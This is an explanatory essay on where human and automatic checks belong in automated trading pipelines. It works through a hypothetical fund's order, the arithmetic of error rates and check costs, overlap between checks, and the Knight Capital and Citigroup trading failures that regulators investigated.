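# Human Checks in Automated Trading Pipelines

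## The stages of an automated trading pipeline and the places where people check it

Automated trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds, currencies and other instruments by software that sets at least some details of each order, such as what to trade, when, how much and at what price. Most professional trading now works this way. In a supervisory briefing, the European Union's securities regulator describes trading without computer algorithms as the exception (ESMA, 2026). The software forms a pipeline of stages from raw market data to completed trades, with each program's output becoming the next program's input.

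Many firms keep people at some stages of an automated pipeline. ESMA still counts trading as algorithmic when a trader must authorise the orders before they leave the firm, because software has chosen their timing, price or size. Firms usually keep people in the pipeline because a machine can make a mistake so large that any competent person would reject it at sight. A person can catch such a mistake only if they have a chance to see it, and that chance varies greatly from one stage to the next.

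### One decision, from data to reconciliation

Suppose a fund holds 150,000 shares of a company, priced at $40 each, and recalculates its holdings every night. After the market closes, the data stage collects the day's prices and volumes, along with other information such as company accounts, removes obvious errors and puts the results in a table. The forecast stage uses the table to calculate an expected return for each stock, which for this company is a gain of 2% over the next month.

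These stages can take hours, since nobody can trade until morning. *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* (Shen, 2021), an editorial by a specialist who had worked on trading algorithms at several banks, describes other inputs that firms prepare on a similar schedule: curves of how volatile a stock tends to be at each minute of the day, computed overnight, and models of how stocks move together, built from end-of-day data. The research that produces a forecasting model takes even longer.

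The next stage uses the forecasts, the risk the fund is willing to take and the cost of trading to set target positions, meaning the number of shares of each company the fund should own tomorrow. The output lists one target per stock, and the target for this company is 250,000 shares. The order stage subtracts the shares the fund already owns and produces an instruction to buy 100,000 more, worth about $4 million.

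Traders call such an instruction a parent order. *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it by its stock, direction (buy or sell), start time, end time and total quantity. Sending the whole quantity at once would reveal the fund's intention and push the price up before the purchase was complete. An execution algorithm therefore splits the parent order into child orders, the smaller orders that reach the exchange.

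*A Stochastic LQR Model for Child Order Placement in Algorithmic Trading* (Shen, 2020) works through an order of this size, to buy 100,000 shares between noon and 3 pm in a stock that trades 2 million shares on an average day. An upper layer of the algorithm splits the three hours into 36 five-minute buckets and gives each a quantity, for example 2,500 shares for the one starting at 1 pm. A lower layer splits that bucket into one-minute bins of 500 shares. Within a bin, the algorithm keeps an offer to buy 100 shares at the best current bid, which is cheaper but may find no seller. Every five or ten seconds it can also buy at the seller's price, which is faster but costs more.

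Other execution software works much faster. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on another asset. Shen wrote in a 2021 editorial that pricing them used to take seconds or minutes, but automated trading requires it to be done in milliseconds or microseconds, which sacrifices some accuracy. An hour contains 3.6 billion microseconds, so one end of a pipeline can run billions of times faster than the other.

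In the last stage, reconciliation, the firm compares its own log of trades with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing houses. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), the EU's detailed rulebook for firms that trade by algorithm, requires this comparison in real time wherever those outside parties supply their data in real time. If all went well, the fund now owns 250,000 shares, and that figure feeds the next night's calculation. The order stage will subtract it from the next target and trade on the difference, so any error in the figure carries into the next orders.

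### A mistake that anyone would reject

If one program passes on the order as a value, $4,000,000, and the next program reads it as a number of shares, the fund's parent order becomes an order for 4 million shares. Those shares are worth $160 million, forty times what the fund wanted to trade, and amount to twice the stock's daily trading volume. This is a gross error, meaning an output so far outside the plausible range that a competent person would reject it on sight. Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022 also resulted from confusing value with quantity.

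The same confusion can run the other way. If the software reads a quantity of 100,000 shares as a value of $100,000, it buys 2,500 shares. That order looks normal by itself, and a person would notice the error only by comparing it with the target list. Whether someone can spot an error at sight therefore depends a good deal on what other information they have in front of them.

Firms use pre-trade limits as well as human review to catch oversized orders. These limits automatically test an order's size, price or total exposure before it reaches the market. Shen's 2021 editorial gives an invented but realistic example, a rule that rejects any parent order above $128 million. This rule would reject the $160 million order and return it to the sender, but the order for 2,500 shares would pass, as it would pass any test of maximum size.

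Some large mistakes would also pass. An extra zero would turn the fund's order into one for a million shares, worth $40 million. That is half an average day's trading, but still well under the $128 million limit. Shen suggests that a firm consider lowering a limit if its largest orders over several quarters have reached only 30% of it. If the firm lowers the limit too far, though, it will reject legitimate large orders.

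One way to handle this is to set two thresholds. An order above the lower one triggers a soft block, a warning that the person entering the order can override, and an order above the higher one triggers a hard block, a rejection that the same person can't override. With a soft block at $20 million and a hard block at $128 million, the order with the extra zero brings up a warning, and the trader has to decide whether the fund really wants $40 million. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block require some active effort, such as retyping the order's details. It also rules out getting around a hard block by splitting the rejected order into pieces that each pass.

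Slicing can hide a mistaken order even when nobody is trying to evade a size limit, because execution algorithms slice orders by design. A child order for 100 shares, worth $4,000, will pass any sensible size limit whether its parent is the correct order for 100,000 shares or the mistaken one for 4 million. ESMA therefore expects limits on the parent order and on each child order, plus a check on the running total of the child orders so that an algorithm stuck in a loop cannot keep buying after it has filled the parent order.

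A limit can also sit inside the execution algorithm. Shen, Xu and colleagues had large language models plan how to split parent orders. One order was a sale of 6,000 shares over half an hour, which an even split would divide into 200 shares a minute. The model gives a score between −1 and 1, and a formula uses it to raise or lower the minute's baseline quantity by at most half. Any score in that range keeps a baseline of 200 shares between 100 and 300, whatever the model's reasoning.

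The same study suggests that little money is ordinarily at stake in execution. Its best version beat an even split by about 0.01% of the value traded, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015% to 0.0212%. The test replayed recorded prices from the Shenzhen exchange and sent no real orders, so the gain might well be smaller in a live market. On the fund's $4 million purchase, a 0.01% gain is worth $400. The $160 million order would cost an extra $1.6 million if it raised the fund's average price by 1%, and trying to buy twice a day's volume would surely raise it by more.

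### Who has time to look

A review point is a place between two stages where output waits for a person's approval, or where a person can hold it. The fund could put one after the target list, which is ready before the market opens. The portfolio manager can sort the list by size of change, and 4 million shares next to yesterday's 150,000 would stand out. If no order can leave until she approves the list, the fund has a human in the loop. Once the execution algorithm starts at noon, a trader serves as a human on the loop. He watches its progress on a screen and can step in, but the algorithm keeps buying even if he looks away.

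The number of decisions in the fund's single purchase shows why the arrangement of human checks changes partway through the pipeline. The execution figures below are calculated from Shen's 2020 scheme.

| Decision | Number | Time between one and the next |
|---|---|---|
| Target list for the whole fund | 1 | a day |
| Parent order for this stock | 1 | a day |
| Quantity for a five-minute bucket | 36 | 5 minutes |
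| Quantity for a one-minute bin | 180 | 1 minute |
| Child orders, at 100 shares each | 1,000 | about 11 seconds on average |
| Moments to consider buying at the seller's price | 1,080 to 2,160 | 5 to 10 seconds |

A thousand child orders is probably a high estimate, because Shen's scheme is a theoretical model in which the smallest possible pieces work best. Using data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, *The "double" square-root law* (2025) finds that a parent order typically has around ten child orders when it is at most about 1% of the day's volume, and that the number rises steeply for larger orders. A person could approve ten child orders in three hours without much difficulty, but the fund's purchase is 5% of an average day's volume, so it would probably have more.

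But firms rarely have only one order to work on. Shen wrote in 2021 that large firms trade hundreds or thousands of securities a day. Five hundred parent orders split into ten pieces each make 5,000 child orders, or about one every five seconds over the six and a half hours of a US trading day. Prices can also change while a person reviews an order. The 2020 model treats the best available prices as fixed for about 30 to 60 seconds, and even this is an acknowledged simplification for convenience. A reviewer who takes half a minute over each order will often approve a price that is no longer available.

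Even with unlimited time, a person could judge little from a child order, because a 100-share piece of a disastrous parent order is identical to a 100-share piece of a sound one. The information that would make a person object is earlier in the pipeline, in the parent order and the target list. This seems a stronger reason than speed for putting people there.

In a 2021 editorial, Shen divides the work similarly. He argues that controls on parent and child orders have to be automatic and built into the order system, with manual action left for last resorts such as the kill switch, which cancels a firm's open orders and stops it from sending new ones. This is one practitioner's opinion, and Shen says it may be biased, but the example supports it. If the trader hits the kill switch at 1:30 pm with half the purchase done, the waiting child orders are cancelled and no more are sent, but the 50,000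 shares already bought are not reversed.

The European Commission's rules distribute human checks along the pipeline in much the same way. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm that leads to order execution, and each substantial update. During trading hours, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor the algorithm, and the monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds of the event. Five seconds is less than half the average gap between child orders in the fund's purchase, but software that sends a message every millisecond would send 5,000 messages in that time, before anyone had read the alert. The rules do not require anyone to approve child orders one by one.

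People have more time to check a new model before approving it than they have at any other stage. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten firms that trade with their own money. It describes algorithms that needed sign-off from many parts of the business before they went live. Firms then released them in phases, with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Some of the ten had out-of-date policies or unclear procedures for this, so having time for a check does not guarantee that a firm does it well. A person watching the screen may also miss problems because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of using one's own judgement.

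### A mistake that looks like any other order

Suppose the fund places the original, correct order for 100,000 shares. The forecast is a 2% gain over the month, but the share price falls 5% and the fund loses $200,000 on its new shares. The forecast was wrong, but nothing the pipeline produced was odd. The quantity was reasonable, the price was the market price, and the expected gain was typical of the numbers such models produce every night. A reviewer could have read every line of the target list carefully and approved it.

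This is an ordinary forecasting error, a wrong but plausible view, and it can cost as much as a gross error if a firm repeats it often enough. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) describes a property company that lost over $420 million after its model misjudged prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and its automated system went on to buy more than 6,000 houses. The paper adds that a competitor that used human supervision was relatively unharmed, and uses the comparison to argue for keeping people involved.

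It may be one, but checking each purchase at sight is not the kind of supervision that could have helped. The harm came from thousands of purchases based on the same mistaken forecast of the market, and an inaccurate forecast may not look absurd for any single house. To object, a supervisor would have needed a better forecast than the model's, or at least a reason to distrust the model in a pandemic. The comparison is also weak evidence because the two companies differ in many ways besides supervision.

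A limit on total exposure reduces the harm this kind of error can do, even if nobody recognises the error. The Commission's rulebook requires firms to set limits on a strategy's positions before they deploy the algorithm. If the fund caps its holding in any one company at 300,000 shares, a run of bad forecasts cannot push the holding above the cap, because the cap does not depend on the forecast share price.

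## Why one gross error can stop or ruin a whole pipeline, and what a check is worth

A gross error stops the pipeline if the next program cannot use the faulty output or if a limit rejects it. If the next program accepts the output, every later stage builds on the error.

A gross error could stop or ruin the pipeline of the fund that wants to hold 250,000 shares at $40. If the data stage leaves the price column blank, the forecast program crashes, no target list appears in the morning, and the fund loses a day's trading. A 2% gain over a month on the $4 million purchase is $80,000, so a day's delay costs roughly $4,000.

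Now suppose the data stage records the price as $0.40. The fund wants $10 million of the stock, which at that price is 25 million shares, so the order stage places an order for the 24.85 million the fund doesn't yet own. At the real price, those shares would cost $994 million. The fund's $128 million hard block should reject the order, but it won't if it takes the price from the same table, because it will then value the order at only $9.9 million. A limit on the number of shares would stop the order, since it is more than twelve times a normal day's volume.

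Stopping is usually much the cheaper outcome, and most controls work by turning an error that would spread into one that stops the pipeline.

### Fewer mistakes, but a larger worst loss

Software can make fewer mistakes than people and still expose a firm to a bigger loss. Suppose a trading desk sends 5,000 orders a day, and each wrong order costs $1,000. People entering the orders by hand get one in 500 wrong, so on an average day they make ten mistakes and lose $10,000. Their mistakes are mostly independent, so even their worst day in four years would probably cost less than $25,000.

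The desk then replaces them with software that works perfectly on 999 days out of 1,000. On the other day, about once every four years, a fault makes every order wrong. On average, the software gets one order in 1,000 wrong and its errors cost $5,000 a day, both half the figures for the people. But all of its losses fall on the one bad day, when they total $5 million. That would bankrupt a firm with $3 million of capital, even though the firm could have paid for the people's mistakes out of its revenue for years.

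A person who mistypes one order usually gets the next one right, but a faulty program repeats the same error in every order until someone stops it. *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the Financial System* (Lo, 2017) repeats a corollary to Murphy's law that Lo and Andrei Kirilenko had proposed, that things go wrong "faster and bigger when computers are involved". After the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned that without proper controls, the speed of automated ordering can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event" (quoted in Min and Borch, 2022, *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*).

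People can make enormous single mistakes too, and a whole desk can misread the same instruction. The example is a good reason to limit how much the software can lose in a day, but a weak reason to go back to manual entry, which costs twice as much on average.

### The arithmetic of six stages

A pipeline gives a gross error many chances to occur. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six stages (data, forecast, position, order, execution and reconciliation) has a 0.001 chance of producing a gross error on any run. One run of the whole pipeline then has a 0.999^6 chance of being free of gross errors, or 99.4%. But a daily pipeline makes 1,500 stage runs over 250 trading days, and the chance that none has a gross error is 0.999^1500, or about 22%. At this rate, the firm should expect one or two gross errors a year.

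If a check at every stage catches 90% of the errors there, the rate of uncaught errors falls to 0.0001, and the chance of a year without one rises to 0.9999^1500, or about 86%. Checking only some of the stages helps less, and the benefit depends on which stages are checked.

| Gross errors that a check catches 90% of | Chance that none gets through in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Those of one stage | 28% |
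| Those of the data, forecast and position stages | 44% |
| Those of these three and the order stage | 55% |
| Those of all six stages | 86% |

A single review of the target list could achieve the 44% if errors from the data and forecast stages are still visible in the list. A review of parent orders could achieve the 55% on the same condition. This favours checking late, just before the orders leave, but errors may get harder to recognise as they move through the pipeline. The wrong price of $0.40 is obvious in the price table but much less obvious in an order that appears to be worth $9.9 million.

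The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If bad data feeds instead caused all six stages to fail on the same days, and each stage still failed on one day in 1,000, the chance of a clean year would be 0.999^250, or 78%. The firm would have fewer bad days, but all six stages would fail on each of them.

The error rate is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a stage's rate is below 0.001, a firm would need about 3,000 runs without an error, which is twelve years of daily trading. Replaying old data adds runs, but it doesn't test the stage on situations that have never happened. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible amount of testing can establish the far lower error rates required of software on which lives depend.

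### The O-ring model, and where trading departs from it

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production in 1993 that uses the same multiplication. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because one failed task destroys the value of all the others. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, applies the model to automation. It multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, so the gain from automating one task depends on how well the others are done.

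Making one stage more reliable is therefore worth more when the other stages are already reliable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes the economist David Autor's point that improving any one link in a chain raises the value of improving the rest. If the fund's data stage fails on half of all days, perfecting its execution stage achieves half as much as it would if the data stage never failed.

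An average score can also hide a dangerous stage. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) describes a task made up of five actions, four that a machine can do completely (a score of 1) and one that it cannot safely do at all (a score of 0). The average is 0.8, but the task still needs a person, so the paper scores it by its worst action. Similarly, a pipeline is dangerous if one stage is dangerous, even if the other five are excellent.

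Fewer checks can also be better under the O-ring model. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a chain of AI steps in which a person verifies only the last output. If it is wrong, the AI reruns the whole chain until it succeeds. The expected time is the time one verification takes, divided by the product of the steps' success probabilities. In one example, three steps succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9, and verifying the last takes 4 units of time. The chain takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. Assigning each step separately to the person or the AI, whichever takes less time, brings the total to 35.4 units, because the person then does two steps by hand.

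For six stages that each succeed 99.9% of the time, with each check taking ten minutes, the formula gives about 10 minutes for one check at the end and about 60 for a check at every stage. Six checks take less time than one only when each stage's reliability falls below about 70%. By this logic, a trading firm should remove nearly all its intermediate checks.

The logic fails in trading because the firm cannot simply start over. In the model, a failure only means running the chain again, but a firm that buys 4 million shares by mistake cannot undo the purchase. A final check after execution would find the error only after the money was spent. At least one check therefore has to come before the orders leave the firm, however reliable the stages are.

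A failed task can also do more damage in trading than in the usual O-ring model, where it can destroy at most the value of the product. The fund hoped to earn $80,000 from its correct order, but the mistaken one could cost it $1.6 million, twenty times as much.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth having if the losses it prevents exceed what it costs. For one run of the pipeline, the condition is

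p × d × L > c + f × h

On the left, p is the chance of a gross error, d is the share of such errors that the check catches, and L is the loss avoided by catching one. On the right, c is the cost of the review, f is the share of sound runs that the reviewer wrongly stops, and h is the cost of each false stop.

Suppose p is 0.001 and L is $5 million, as in the software example above, and a reviewer catches 90% of gross errors. The check prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.9 × $5 million, or $4,500 a run. If the reviewer's time costs $100 a run, and she wrongly stops 5% of runs at a cost of $20,000 each, the check costs $100 + 0.05 × $20,000, or $1,100 a run. The check therefore saves a net $3,400 a run, or $850,000 a year at 250 runs a year.

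Nearly all of the cost comes from false stops, which firms may well overlook because no single one is dramatic. A 5% rate means twelve or thirteen false stops a year. *Computer trading and systemic risk* (Bloomfield and Wetherilt, 2012), a review for the UK government, compares financial controls with the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Nuclear engineers specify how often a protection system may fail when needed and how often it may act unnecessarily, for example once in ten years. These measures correspond to 1 − d and f. The review found no formal way of stating either measure for the controls in financial markets.

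Now suppose the firm adds an automatic limit that catches 80% of gross errors before they reach the reviewer. That leaves 0.0002 gross errors per run. If she catches half of them, her check prevents an average loss of 0.0002 × 0.5 × $5 million, or $500 a run. The check still costs $1,100, so it no longer saves more than it costs.

The check would be worth its cost again if the reviewer stopped fewer sound runs. With fewer than five false stops a year, it would cost less than $500 a run. It would also be worth its cost if the loss at stake, L, were above $11 million. This matters for a firm that one error could ruin, because L then includes the business itself and all its future profits. If L is $50 million, the same reviewer, catching half of what the limit misses, is worth $5,000 a run. Two firms with identical software and staff can therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the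 same check.

### Why two checks often miss the same errors

The reviewer's detection rate fell from 90% to 50% when the firm added the limit, although she was no less careful than before. Out of 100 gross errors, she would catch 90 on her own. The limit catches 80, and if she would have caught all of those anyway, she catches only 10 of the remaining 20. Together, the two checks then catch 90, the same number she would catch alone.

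Such an overlap is plausible because a limit and a person can both easily reject very large orders. The remaining errors will include ones like the normal-looking order for 2,500 shares. The next table shows how the reviewer's value depends on the overlap.

| Arrangement | Share she catches of the errors that reach her | Loss she prevents per run |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 90% | $4,500 |
| Limit first, and she would have caught everything it catches | 50% | $500 |
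| Limit first, her misses unrelated to its misses | 90% | $900 |
| Limit first, and she catches everything it misses | 100% | $1,000 |

At $1,100 a run, she costs more than she saves in all three arrangements with a limit. But if the overlap were complete, a firm that used her original 90% for the remaining errors would value her at almost double the true figure.

Software engineers have studied the same problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether they do. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers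 ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

Twenty-three of the versions were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, but two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. That is about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. The shared faults often came from the same misunderstanding. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

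The experiment used one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of professional experience, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to others. The question is current again because large language models make extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. Versions from the same model seem, if anything, more likely to share misunderstandings than versions by 27 different students.

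Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, explain mathematically why checks overlap. Some errors are harder to find than others. Write a(i) for the chance that check A misses error i, and b(i) for the chance that check B misses it. Even if the checks work separately on each error, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen one is

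average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when the errors that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. If B repeats A, the covariance equals the variance of a, which is zero only if every error is equally hard to find. Otherwise, repeating a check catches fewer errors than two independent checks would. In an extreme case, a reviewer catches every error of nine kinds and none of a tenth, and all ten kinds are equally common, so her detection rate is 90%. Two independent reviewers at 90% would catch 99% between them, but adding a second reviewer exactly like her would leave the total at 90%.

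The covariance can also be negative, when one check is strong where the other is weak. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on railway-signalling software, in which 27 students read the code and 36 ran tests on it to find 16 planted faults. The readers missed 43% of the faults on average and the testers 48%, but they missed different ones. One fault escaped 94% of the testers and only 15% of the readers, while another escaped 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers.

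| Combination | Faults missed, from the data | Faults missed, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readings | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two rounds of testing | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One of each | 18.9% | 20.6% |

These are estimates from individual results, since the experiment did not pair people up, and sixteen faults is a small sample. Testing was the weaker method on its own, but by these estimates, a code reading followed by a test was better than two code readings.

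A trading firm should likewise prefer a reviewer who looks at different information from the machine over a slightly more accurate one who looks at the same information. With the $0.40 price, a portfolio manager who reads only the dollar values on the target list would miss the error, as the hard block does, because the position looks like an ordinary $10 million one. A colleague who checks the share price against another source, or compares the order with the stock's daily volume, would find the error in seconds.

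The same reasoning determines how to measure d. A firm learns little from testing its reviewer on an order for 4 million shares if the hard block would reject it before she saw it. The test should use errors that would pass all the earlier checks, like the order for a million shares or the one for 2,500. At a rate of 0.0002 per run, one such error reaches her every twenty years on average, so the firm would have to plant them to measure her detection rate.

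### Whether another check can make things worse

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that a check often changes a system in ways other than catching errors or stopping sound work, the only effects the cost condition counts. He developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The theory holds that some technological systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them, because the systems combine two properties. Min and Borch, who use the theory to analyse automated markets, describe both.

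The first property is complex interactions, which are sequences of events that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or immediately understand. In a small example, the fund's price table and its hard block look like separate parts of the pipeline, but one wrong number disables both. The second property is tight coupling, in which the output of one part feeds straight into another and leaves little time or slack to intervene. The fund's overnight stages are loosely coupled, because someone can correct a bad midnight forecast in the morning. Its execution stage is tightly coupled, and a market full of algorithms that respond to one another in microseconds is even more so.

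Perrow objects that extra safeguards are also parts of the system. They make it more complex, interact with other parts in unforeseen ways, and can make people overconfident. Suppose the fund buys one bank's shares and sells another's, so that a fall in all bank shares would do it little harm. Even if every component works as its designers intended, a limit could wrongly reject the sale while the purchase goes ahead. The fund would then be exposed to a fall in bank shares, a risk that nobody chose to take.

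Min and Borch find the same pattern in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Delays at the New York Stock Exchange made its data look unreliable, and many algorithms stopped trading, as they were designed to do. Each stop protected a firm from trading on bad data, but according to Min and Borch, the stops together deepened the fall. They also report that prices recovered after the Chicago futures exchange halted all trading for five seconds. That makes it hard to conclude that safeguards only do harm, although it doesn't prove that the halt caused the recovery.

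Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, reject Perrow's pessimism and argue that good organisation can prevent serious accidents for long periods. Perrow's theory also gives no accident rate, so a firm can't use it to decide whether a particular check is worth its cost. But the firm can include the overconfidence he describes when it calculates the check's value. Bloomfield and Wetherilt likewise note that safety measures can change people's behaviour and so work less well than their designers expected.

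Suppose staff at the earlier stages become less careful because they know that someone will review their work. If the reviewer is the only check and catches 90% of gross errors, the staff's error rate would have to rise more than tenfold to leave the firm worse off than without her. If she comes after the automatic limit and catches half of what it misses, the error rate would only have to more than double. Perrow's objection is therefore strongest against the third or fourth check in a row, where each new check catches little and everyone can assume that another will find the problem.

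It also seems stronger against some kinds of check than others. An automatic control that acts during trading adds another fast component to the already tightly coupled part of the pipeline. Holding the target list until a portfolio manager has read it loosens the coupling, because it adds an hour of slack at a point where the fund has time to spare.

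## Trading failures that regulators investigated

The fund's errors so far have been hypothetical, but real firms have made much larger ones. After a few of these, regulators examined the records and published who could have seen the error, when, and what they did about it. Three such cases are the broker Knight Capital in 2012, Citigroup's London trading desk in 2022, and the fund manager AXA Rosenberg from 2007 to 2009. A fourth case, a Citigroup account credit in 2024, involved no trade and is known publicly only through the press, but one person's whole task was to check the entry.

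### Knight Capital and the server that kept its old code

Knight's order router, SMARS, handled the execution stage. It took parent orders from the firm's other systems and sent child orders to the exchanges. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, so a fault in the router could do a lot of damage quickly. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault that caused the accident to nine years earlier.

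In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function of the router, but left its code on the servers. Power Peg counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step earlier in the program, which disabled it for Power Peg. Nobody tested Power Peg after the change. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on.

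In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would handle small investors' orders from 1 August. The programmers meant the new code to replace Power Peg and reused its switch, a yes-or-no flag on each order. A "yes" sent the order to the new function on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

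The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened. After some customers sent orders for early trading, one of Knight's systems began to email a group of staff about an error in the router. It had sent 97 of these emails by 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that acting on them could have prevented the accident. That seems right, but the emails described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A busy reader might well have found this reassuring, since it was alarming only to someone who knew that Power Peg should no longer have been in the router.

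When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth began sending child orders without stopping. Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares of 154 companies, or about 1,500 trades a second. The average trade was for about 100 shares, the same as the fund's ordinary child orders, so a limit on the size of a single order would not have blocked them.

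Knight had automatic controls, but most of them were in the wrong place. The systems that received and managed customer orders all checked for errors before passing the orders on, but the 212 orders contained no errors at that point. The router limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the limit didn't apply to orders like these, which arrived before the open for the opening auction. Another of Knight's systems recorded that the parent orders were completely filled, but that information never reached the router. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A running total of child orders, which ESMA now expects, makes this comparison.

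Knight also had humans on the loop. At the open, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to any unfilled order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display it, raised no alert when a position exceeded it, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large ones came from. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares that it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion that it did not own. Together these positions were more than 3,000 times the limit.

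Knight's technology staff searched for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. According to the SEC's account, this made the problem worse, because all eight servers now had the old code and more customer orders set off Power Peg. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first guess when a system breaks on the day of a change, but the account does not establish whether this was the first repair they tried.

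According to the SEC, the staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A system can be disconnected before anyone understands the fault. Losses averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so ten minutes of diagnosis cost roughly $100 million.

Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million. It struggled to meet its capital requirements, and within a year its parent company had combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

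Knight had a smaller accident ten months earlier, in October 2011. One of its desks ran a weekend disaster recovery test and kept using the test data to generate prices on Monday morning, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system that had failed and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. Its compliance reviews likewise listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight already had a technique for stopping trading automatically, since one of its trading groups used strategies that shut down when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

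### Citigroup and the $444 billion basket

Knight's fault was in code that nobody was looking at, but at Citigroup ten years later, the trader who made the error looked at it several times. Two UK regulators fined the bank's London trading company: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices behaviour in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large financial firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the events almost minute by minute.

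On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a client asked Citigroup to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index. To offset part of the bank's resulting exposure, a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a group of orders in many stocks sent together. The desk's tool for building baskets was not working that morning, so the trader entered the basket directly into the order system.

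The entry form had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for its quantity in units of a European index. The trader wanted a basket worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the quantity box. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the system built a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended value. The basket contained orders in 349 stocks across 13 countries.

The trader then checked the total, which should have exposed the mistake. But the field the trader checked multiplied the quantity by the index's closing price from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which is what someone selling $58 million of shares would expect to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them. An empty field would have been safer, because the trader would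 have had to look elsewhere.

At 8:56 the system opened a window with 711 warnings in one list. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could proceed without reading the rest. The most useful warning was a soft block on any basket worth more than $100 million in total. It was at the bottom of the list, and because of the same missing data, it reported that the system could not find the value. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them.

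The hard blocks in the same window still rejected any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. That left 291 orders with an average value of about $670 million. A short final confirmation window showed their total value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

The basket then shrank in stages, as the FCA set out:

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
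|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks reject the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trader confirms the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| Trading system refuses orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Execution algorithm receives the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
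| Orders still active when the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Only $1.4 billion of the $189 billion was sold, in just under 14 minutes, because the algorithm spread its orders over the whole day in proportion to the usual trading volume. This gave people time to notice before most of the shares had gone.

Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The bank also paid about £62 million for the two fines.

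### The missing block, and the people who were watching

Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the value of a whole basket. The equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket. That conclusion is well supported, since the software would only have had to compare $444 billion with $4 billion, although the block would have needed to get its total from somewhere other than the broken data feed.

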